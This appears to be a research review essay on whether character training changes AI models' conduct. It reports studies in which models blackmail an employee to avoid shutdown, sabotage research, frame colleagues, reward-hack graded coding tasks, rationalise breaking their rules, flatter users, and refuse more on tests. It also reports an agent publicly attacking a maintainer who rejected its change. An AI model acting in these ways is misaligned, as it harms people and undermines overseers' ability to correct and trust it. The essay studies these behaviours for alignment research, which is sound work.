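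After training, the models cheated less on short written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note that would be graded by counting words like "grateful". But they cheated about as often as the original model on software tasks that could only be passed by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. In a separate test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the original.

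The researchers then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. Mixing in chat questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, didn't reduce the cheating, even though they made up about a quarter of the training. On the short written tasks, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model after the same training, so they kept some of the trait in the setting where they had learned it, even though they behaved differently in code.

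Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had more success in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used realistic conversations to train 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the researchers hadn't specifically trained it to behave well with them.

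Training a model on good behaviour in health conversations alone raised its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.14 to 0.40. So training on one kind of conversation can improve a model's conduct in a very different kind of work.

The scoring may help explain why. Each conversation had its own criteria, many of which concerned what the answer did. In one example, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier but the user can't find. A good answer has to withdraw the claim, avoid inventing references and offer only claims that the user can check, so a humble apology alone wouldn't be enough. Rewarding general helpfulness on the multi-domain conversations produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-specific reward produced significant improvements on seven.

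The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, so they can't show that the criteria caused the difference in results. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded cheating directly in their later experiments, which is a much harder test for a trained trait. But OpenAI's result is evidence about rewarding good conduct in conversation, and developers shouldn't expect the same result from a reward for sounding truthful.

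### Does character training protect against later harm?

If a trained character is stable, it might also make a model less prone to emergent misalignment. Researchers tested this by training Maiya and colleagues' personas on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then asked them unrelated questions and had a judge model score the answers for alignment.

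Without character training, 7.0% of Qwen's answers were severely misaligned. With it, the rate ranged from 4.4% for the humorous persona to 6.0%, and it was lower even for the misaligned persona. Each rate comes from 1,200 answers, so a fall from 7.0% to 6.0% could easily be chance, but the fall to 4.4% probably isn't.

Humour has no obvious connection with safety, so the protection may not come from the content of the trait. The researchers think character training teaches a model to judge context, so it doesn't treat a narrow set of examples as a guide to its whole character. A simpler explanation is that any extra fine-tuning makes a model harder to change. The experiment lacked the control that would test this, a model trained for just as long on neutral text.

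The misaligned persona's result also casts some doubt on the scoring. Before the harmful training, this persona scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment, although its constitution describes taking pleasure in causing harm. The constitution also calls for hiding any malice, so the judge may have missed it.

Most personas protected Llama as well. The main exception was the sarcastic version, which had an average alignment score of 65.9 after harmful training, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training. The sycophantic version scored 91.2.

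Khursheed and colleagues found a similarly general effect when they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers 82% of the time and the character-trained models 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The delay was similar for a character-trained model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the rule didn't cause it.

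Jagadeesh and colleagues report stronger protection. They trained models to give bad medical advice and measured the effect on a general test of misalignment, scored from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits. Both models became much worse at answering health questions. The comparison model had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not just the trait training, so the researchers acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning of any kind might have given the same protection.

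### Values in a model's private reasoning

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the flourishing constitution. The test pressured the model to comply with harmful requests and gave it a hidden space for reasoning. The model volunteered an account of its good motives every time and never complied. Its account matched its conduct, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other, because training on the constitution could have produced both.

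A commenter predicts that the effect of rewarding such statements depends on how sincere they sound. If they read like an attempt to look virtuous, the commenter expects the good behaviour to be "like a mask", with unpredictable results in new situations. The prediction fits persona selection, but the commenter offers no experimental evidence.

Khursheed and colleagues show that a model can also use the language of its constitution to excuse breaking it. After the training that rewarded harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One model described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon".

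## Does teaching the reasons for a trait work better than showing it?

The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained had learned a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm, but they argued their way around it. In principle, a model that also learns the reason for a rule should be better at telling when it applies. Developers have tested this idea mostly on agentic misalignment, in which a model that can act through tools harms someone to protect itself or its goals. In one test scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Anthropic also cites a real case in which a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

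### Declining with and without a reason

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chats without tools. When scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to lower this rate.

They first had Claude generate many similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do the harmful thing, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed an assistant refusing in nearly the same situation.

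The researchers then had Claude write new replies under instructions to, for example, act openly, oppose deception and object to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training. Claude also declined in the new replies, but it more often explained why in ethical terms, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The explanations were in the visible replies because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

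| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant declines and reasons about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Persona selection offers a possible explanation for why teaching reasons would help. An assistant might refuse to sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, because someone might notice or because it has other work to do. A refusal without a reason is consistent with all three motives, and assistants with these motives would behave differently once nobody was watching. If the assistant also explains that sabotage is wrong, the first motive becomes more likely, but it could still be a character that gives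 good reasons and ignores them. In one transcript, a model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and then decided that its assigned goal mattered more.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the examples written under the added instructions may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. In one of them, the assistant plans to document an unfair performance metric and object to it through proper channels. In a sample written without those instructions, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system but spends most of the reply on its own goals.

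Training on well-behaved replies reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them, because the replies were so unlike what the instruction would have produced. Wichers and colleagues' formula for inoculation prompting predicts this result.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training data put the user, rather than the assistant, in the difficult position. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold because it doesn't know the grid well enough. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests letting the system make small, reversible changes on its own, and says operations staff and executives should be involved in the decision.

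Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

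This is some of the best evidence that training on words alone can change conduct. The model only wrote chat replies during this training, yet it then behaved differently when it had tools and a reason to misuse them. But the replies worked through particular cases, and the assistant didn't need to call itself honest or humble. Giving advice is also conduct, and the assistant in the power-grid example admits what it doesn't know and resists weakening human oversight, which is close to what the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues also generated the dilemmas by starting from the misbehaviour they wanted to prevent, so the training was closer to the test than its format suggests.

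Nearly all of the benefit depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude reread each reply alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The first drafts were already thoughtful advice, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so training on thoughtful-sounding text was not enough. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons or by improving the advice. They also didn't compare the rewritten replies with replies to the same dilemmas that only sound principled, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

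Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice improved the model's behaviour in four settings unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion.

The team also filtered out training replies that opened by validating the user's emotions, thinking they might encourage the model to confirm delusions. The retrained model used such openings less often (20% of the time instead of 26%) but confirmed delusions about as often as before. The change in style was small, so this is only weak evidence that validating emotions and confirming delusions are separate. Another dataset was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example looked reasonable, but the model learned to ask for it even when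 the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when it played an AI that wasn't named Claude.

They therefore trained base models on generated documents before any chat training. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that act in line with it. None was specifically about blackmail. After a little ordinary chat training, a model trained on a large set of both kinds of document blackmailed people 19% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained without them.

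The stories could use narration and inner monologue to show a character's reasons as well as its actions. Many were about difficult everyday conversations in which the AI sets boundaries or handles criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

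### Reciting or internalising

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues tested models that differed in their document training on factual recall, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail scenarios. Models that recalled the constitution better gave better answers to the open-ended questions and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalised the constitution.

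The correlation between recall and conduct is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on different amounts of text and more training could improve each separately. Still, if the models had only memorised the text, there would be no reason for their rate of blackmail to fall.

The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They had apparently learned some things about a character called Claude that they didn't apply to themselves. This difference remained after training on good examples of the assistant discussing its values, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it.

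A model can also learn to list traits well before it acts on them. Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of failed attempts, document training helped on most of the team's behavioural tests, while training on chat examples helped on all of them.

### One set of examples, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to control what a model learns from later examples. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, and a model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave.

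In the simplest experiment, researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set of documents attributed a liking for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese, to valuing affordability, and the other attributed it to a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

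The experiment suggests that documents read beforehand can affect which character a model learns from ambiguous examples, such as humble replies.

A replication gave less consistent results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and asked whether documents and chats together did more than the sum of their separate effects:

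extra effect = *T*(both) − *T*(documents only) − *T*(chats only) + *T*(neither)

*T* is how strongly the model shows the value. If a model took the pro-American option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with documents only, 45% with chats only and 70% with both, the extra effect would be 70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15 percentage points. The effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations of model and value, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from chance in the other five. For Llama, it was 16 points for the pro-American value and slightly negative for affordability. In several models, the documents shifted the value about as much without the cheese chats as with them.

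The method worked more reliably on agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain why an AI shouldn't let a fear of being shut down distort its judgment. Training on documents about this spec and then on chats that followed it cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on chats that included step-by-step reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of those chats, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Baines and colleagues reproduced the main result on both models.

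### Is it the reason that helps?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of a stated reason on a habit with no moral content. They trained Qwen3-4B to put the answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it other kinds of question.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
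| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The last sentence helped most, although it states a policy without giving a reason. The model probably learned to write the sentence and then continue in a way that fits it. But the neutral remark had more than half the effect, and the researchers can't explain why. So when a model trained on explanations generalises better, the content of the explanations may be only part of the cause.

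Li and colleagues compared kinds of spec more directly. Their three specs had the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, equally long, added detailed subrules instead. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse breaking it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such excuses was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

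Khursheed and colleagues found that teaching a model reasons for its rules made little difference to how it behaved, either before or after training that rewarded breaking the rules. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions: one gave no reasons for its rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from support for America. When asked to explain their choices, the models trained on the last two gave the reasons they had learned. But the model with the American rationale justified not following the rule against harm about as often as the others.

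The quality of the reasons may explain the disagreement. Getting the world to trust American AI is a poor reason to avoid harm, and it gives little guidance when America's reputation isn't at stake. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution. But their result shows that a model can learn to state a reason for its conduct without that reason influencing the conduct much.

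Descriptions also seem to work better with examples. Baines and colleagues trained models to assign crews to trading voyages under an invented charter, but left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time if it had read documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing the two rules in use with general descriptions of the rules.

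### OpenAI's negative result

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining a model on text about AIs changes how it acts as an AI. The researchers pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some with added documents about AIs in dangerous situations. One set of documents described AIs choosing well and explained why they avoided the alternative. In short scenarios with a good and a bad option, the model without added documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with this set added did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%.

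The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of these scenarios, and a commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* post suspects that much of the effect comes from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The share of bad choices still fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, for which the researchers wrote no documents. But those questions had the same two-option format, and none of the tests required the model to take any action beyond answering.

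OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training, mainly on maths, code and question answering, but no safety training.

The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the two document-trained copies behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one broad test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly on agent tasks, which tested for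 covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems.

So training on documents about good AIs changed the model's answers to questions like those in the documents but not its behavior as an agent. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made safety problems more salient to the model. A similarly surprising result from Tice and colleagues' earlier study supports this idea. After post-training, their model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did.

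### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs facing safety dilemmas | The same collection | Claude's constitution and stories in line with it |
| Tokens | About 5.5 billion | About 340 million | Over 300 million |
| Later training | General chat and preferences, including some safety examples | Reasoning, maths and code, with no safety examples | General chat; in some runs, reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour |
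| Main tests | Two-option questions | Questions, chat and agent tasks | Blackmail, sabotage and framing |

Anthropic's documents changed how models behaved and OpenAI's didn't. The reason may be that Anthropic's repeatedly describe one detailed character, whose traits a model could learn as a set, while OpenAI's describe many unrelated AIs in isolated dilemmas. Neither the amount of text nor the mere presence of reasons explains the difference, because the two companies used similar amounts and OpenAI's documents also give reasons for the AIs' choices.

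Later training is probably more important. Li and colleagues found that training on documents and then on examples of the intended behaviour worked much better than training on either alone. OpenAI's model had no such examples, and its reasoning training rewarded correct solutions regardless of the character that produced them. In Anthropic's runs, the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, and the documents' benefit lasted.

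The tests differ too. Cheating on impossible coding tasks is a form of reward hacking, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. On OpenAI's own blackmail test, though, the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs behaved better than the one that had read about badly behaved ones. So the two companies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

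### When later training points the other way

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, then rewarded them for reward hacking. They hoped the documents would keep the models from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking more favourably but still became broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting prevented the broader misalignment in the same setting. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more predictably than they override old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

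Further training can weaken what a model has learned, even when it includes no bad examples. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' finished models and trained them further on ordinary tasks. At its worst point, the model originally trained only on chats had lost 88% of its improvement on agentic misalignment, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. They ran this comparison once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

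A few conflicting examples can do more damage. In the crew-assignment experiment, Baines and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When price and the charter later conflicted, a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training decisions (2%) with ones that chose the cheaper crew against the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

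Persona selection makes this less surprising, because only the conflicting decisions distinguish the two motives. If each such decision were twice as likely to come from a profit-seeker as from a rule-follower, ten would multiply the odds in favour of the profit-seeker by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A real trait such as honesty might also last longer than an invented shipping charter, because it has more support in pretraining. In tests of agentic misalignment, replacing 2% of the chats with bad examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% when it had been trained on the documents. Without the documents, the rate after the same change was 65%.

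The charter-trained model's descriptions of itself hardly changed. In chat, the version that now usually chose the cheaper crew still gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. It did so about as often as the version that followed the charter.

Baines and colleagues saw the same split when they used reinforcement learning on a Gemma model that reasons before it answers. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, but then chose the cheapest one.

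## Does rewarding a display differ from training on examples of it?

The Gemma model that quoted its charter and then chose the cheapest crew was trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the other models described so far learned from finished text, and the two methods strengthen different things.

### What each method strengthens

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write words someone else chose, even if it would almost never have written them before. Reinforcement learning works on replies the model writes itself. An assistant that never admits a mistake can therefore learn to admit mistakes from examples, but a reward can't teach this until the assistant happens to admit one.

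When one of those replies scores well, training strengthens whatever in the model produced it. That might be a tendency to take objections seriously, a habit of apologising, or skill at predicting what the grader will reward.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of training is then:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

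Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user points out a real mistake, each reward is worth 1 point, and β is 0.5. A reward then multiplies a reply's weight by e², or about 7.4.

| Reply | Before training | Humble wording rewarded | Fixing the mistake rewarded | Both rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humble, fixes the mistake | 20% | 51% | 35% | 76% |
| Humble, leaves it | 10% | 25% | 2% | 5% |
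| Blunt, fixes the mistake | 30% | 10% | 53% | 16% |
| Blunt, leaves it | 40% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| **All replies that fix it** | 50% | 61% | 88% | 92% |

Rewarding humble wording raises the share of replies that fix the mistake from 50% to 61%, because humble replies already fixed it more often than blunt ones did. But even a very strong reward for wording couldn't raise that share above 67%, the share among humble replies at the start. If the model's humble replies had mostly been evasive, the same reward would have made fixes rarer.

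The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward on one kind of prompt also changes its behaviour on others. The two views of trait training differ about those other changes. Real training also depends on which replies the model samples early on, so two runs with the same reward can produce models that behave differently.

### Training on a model's own words

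Some methods fall between reward and imitation. In on-policy distillation, which Dhoot and colleagues used for their risk-averse models, the model writes its own replies and a teacher model indicates how probable each word should have been.

*OSPD* (2026) reports that a method of this kind kept models in character better than supervised fine-tuning did, scoring 3.51 against 3.00 on a test called CharacterBench. Training on the outputs of a teacher ten times larger scored 3.27. However, these scores measure whether a model keeps up a persona in dialogue, so they are evidence about displaying a trait rather than having it.

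There is also an argument that training a model on its own words should affect how it acts. A character-trained model often states a good motive and then acts on it. If training rewards both together, the processes that produce the motive may become more closely tied to those that produce the action. Words copied from another model might not be as closely connected to the model's actions.

The argument fails for a deceptive model. Suppose a model states good motives and behaves well only because doing so serves a hidden goal. Training it on its own replies would strengthen the link between that goal and the good behaviour. Another model's text might come from different internal processes, so training on it could weaken the deceptive ones. This suggests training a model on other models' text until it is trustworthy and on its own text afterwards, though developers can't easily tell when it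 has become trustworthy.

In an online discussion of this argument, one reader had expected weight decay to make unused deceptive processes fade. They were surprised that, in an earlier experiment on models with hidden behaviour, weight decay didn't remove the behaviour any faster than ordinary training did. They wondered whether hidden behaviour subtly affects all the text a model produces, so that training on that text would preserve the behaviour. They also questioned whether character training needs reinforcement learning, since supervised examples are enough to cause emergent misalignment. The person who proposed the argument called it handwavy, and nobody has tested it directly.

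### What raters and judge models prefer

The behavior a reward strengthens also depends on the preferences of whoever gives it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. A judge model rated how much each reply agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

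| Source of the choices | All claims by users | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, so the claim that human raters teach models to flatter is too simple. Still, training on Chatbot Arena votes would reward agreement with false moral claims, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it.

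Judge models don't always rate behaviour as people do. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions on "responsiveness", a broad factor that covers being adaptable and engaged, correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings of their replies but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the gap. It could be partly chance, since the study covered only 25 models, but it suggests that judge models and the models they rate may share a standard for a good assistant that people don't. If so, a developer who compared a model's self-description with a judge model's ratings might find that they agree but learn little about how the model behaves.

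Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for meeting lists of criteria on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and three stronger models checked its judgments. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the points GPT-4o-mini had newly awarded, and by the end they rejected 65%. A common error was to give credit for something the reply only implied, or for part of what a criterion required.

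A stronger judge reduced these errors but didn't fix the criteria. Judges using the lists preferred the trained model, while judges rating overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to criteria that check whether something is present. "Expresses uncertainty" would be such a criterion, and a model could meet it by adding a phrase to every reply.

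*Echo-N1* (2025) reports something similar for empathy. Its reward model picked the more empathetic reply 93.3% of the time on familiar kinds of comparison and 69% of the time on unfamiliar ones. When training used only the score for the final reply, that score soon stopped rising, and performance on held-out examples then fell. The model being trained had begun to exploit quirks of style. Adding a reward for its reasoning prevented the decline.

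### When the judge scores a trait

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effects of training on such scores. They had a judge model turn values like empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria. For each value, one version of the criteria emphasised it and another played it down. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the two versions.

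After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the emphasised versions agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. This is some of the best evidence on the question, because the model and training method stayed the same and only the criteria changed. But the effect is small, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The judge could also see whether a reply agreed with the user, so part of the reward may have been for agreement itself rather than for a supportive tone.

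Other experiments penalised the display of a bad trait. Hadida and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with a judge that penalised sycophancy in their written reasoning. The models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted, but their final answers stayed sycophantic, which is what the separable-layer view predicts.

A smaller experiment penalised the whole reply. Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions after a user had confidently suggested a wrong answer. One version rewarded correct answers, and another also subtracted points for deferring to the user. The judge's deference rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100 in two runs with the penalty, and by 3.0 points when only correctness was rewarded. Accuracy rose in every version.

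Yet the replies written under the penalty activated the sycophancy persona vector more strongly than before. The text of the replies caused this, since it had the same effect on the original model. When the researcher also penalised the vector's activity, that activity fell sharply, but the judge's rating no longer fell significantly. It isn't clear which measure was more accurate, but the result shows that a persona vector can stop matching a judge's ratings once training targets either measure.

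### Rewarding what a reply does

Many of the criteria that Jagadeesh and colleagues used at OpenAI concerned what a reply did. In one example, important visitors are due in 50 minutes, and the director wants the lights on a fleet of 620 robots to look brighter, which would take a software update. A good answer has to recommend the least risky option, limit any update to a few robots that are charging, say when to abort, and state the remaining risk. The judge could read only text, but giving advice in a conversation is itself a form of conduct, and a cautious tone alone wouldn't have met these criteria.

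Some of the 15 traits were closer to displays. "Metacognitive transparency", for example, means making assumptions and uncertainty visible to the reader. The study didn't separate the traits' effects, so it can't show whether rewarding this one alone would have changed anything else.

The effects of trait training extended to topics absent from the training conversations. The model trained only on health conversations outperformed its comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests. The trait-trained model was also less affected by a prompt to give poor medical guidance. Its average score on five health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful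 guidance.

The trait-trained model refused more often than the comparison model on the alignment tests (23.9% of the time versus 13.2%), which makes their scores harder to compare. When the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits it had been trained on, and on the other 13 the average gain was about 0.06.

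| Test | Refusals, comparison model | Refusals, trait-trained model | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Not deceiving when using tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Not scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusing can be the right response in a test of scheming, so the gains there may be real, but they look more like caution than a general increase in honesty. The coding result is better evidence of a trait because the model cheated less while also refusing less. However, in a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the two models misbehaved at about the same rate (47% and 50%).

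The choice of reward mattered, since rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations had no significant effect. But the study didn't test rewarding answers for sounding truthful, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit that reward would have given.

### Does gaming a grader spread?

A model that learns to please a judge without having the trait might learn something worse than how to talk as if it had it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat on graded coding tasks, then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that counted as passing. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they also began to misbehave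 in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research.

This is evidence that a reward can change a model's conduct well beyond the rewarded task. Inoculation prompting worked here too. When the prompts described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

Attempts to repeat the result on open models have had mixed success. In one, models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families often learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour varied a lot between runs and appeared mostly on one or two tests, such as whether the model would frame a colleague. In another, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many different coding tasks without first teaching them any ways to cheat. Both models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But they showed almost no wider misalignment, even when the prompts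 described cheating as profoundly unsafe.

Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make the same two models broadly misaligned. This is one of the few comparisons of reward and imitation on the same models, and it suggests that imitation changes character more easily than reward does. But the examples and the coding tasks taught different kinds of bad behaviour, so the training method may not be what caused the different results. The researchers think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to cheat, though more training might have changed that.

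On the persona view, gaming a judge that scores character probably does less to suggest a bad character than cheating on code does. A model that replaces a test file is plainly defeating the purpose of the test, and many people whose writing is in the pretraining text would call that dishonest. But adding "I could be wrong" to a reply breaks no rule, and many honest people say it out of habit.

The cases become more alike if the model represents its display as false. For example, a model might reason that the grader likes humility and then claim to have checked something it hadn't. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewarding this could do wider harm, but nobody seems to have tested that.

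### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would give copies of one model the same prompts, judge, length limit and amount of training, and change only the reward. For humility, each prompt could contain an earlier answer by the model and a user's objection, which is right half the time. The copies would earn rewards for one of four things:

- humble wording
- good conduct, meaning giving up wrong answers and keeping right ones
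- both
- a neutral habit of style, such as short sentences

The reward for wording must not depend on conduct at all. In the worked example above, this reward raised the share of fixes partly because humble replies happened to contain more of them. Training could prevent this by comparing each reply's wording only with that of other replies with the same decision. Any change in conduct would then have to be a side effect of learning the words.

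A fifth copy would learn by supervised fine-tuning on replies from the copy rewarded for wording. The two copies would write in much the same way, so a difference in their behavior would suggest that the training method caused it.

The main tests should be agent tasks unlike the training conversations. For example, the model might edit a file based on an assumption that a later search result contradicts, or receive a mistaken correction from a colleague. The researchers would score the finished file and ignore the wording. A suitable measure is:

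humility = P(revises | it was wrong) − P(revises | it was right)

A model that revises 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones scores 0.5. A timid model that revises 90% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones scores only 0.05, although it corrects more mistakes.

| Reward | If words change the character | If wording is a separate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Humble wording | Conduct on agent tasks changes, perhaps towards timidity | Conduct matches the neutral-style copy |
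| Good conduct | Conduct improves on agent tasks, and wording becomes humbler | Conduct may improve, but wording stays the same |
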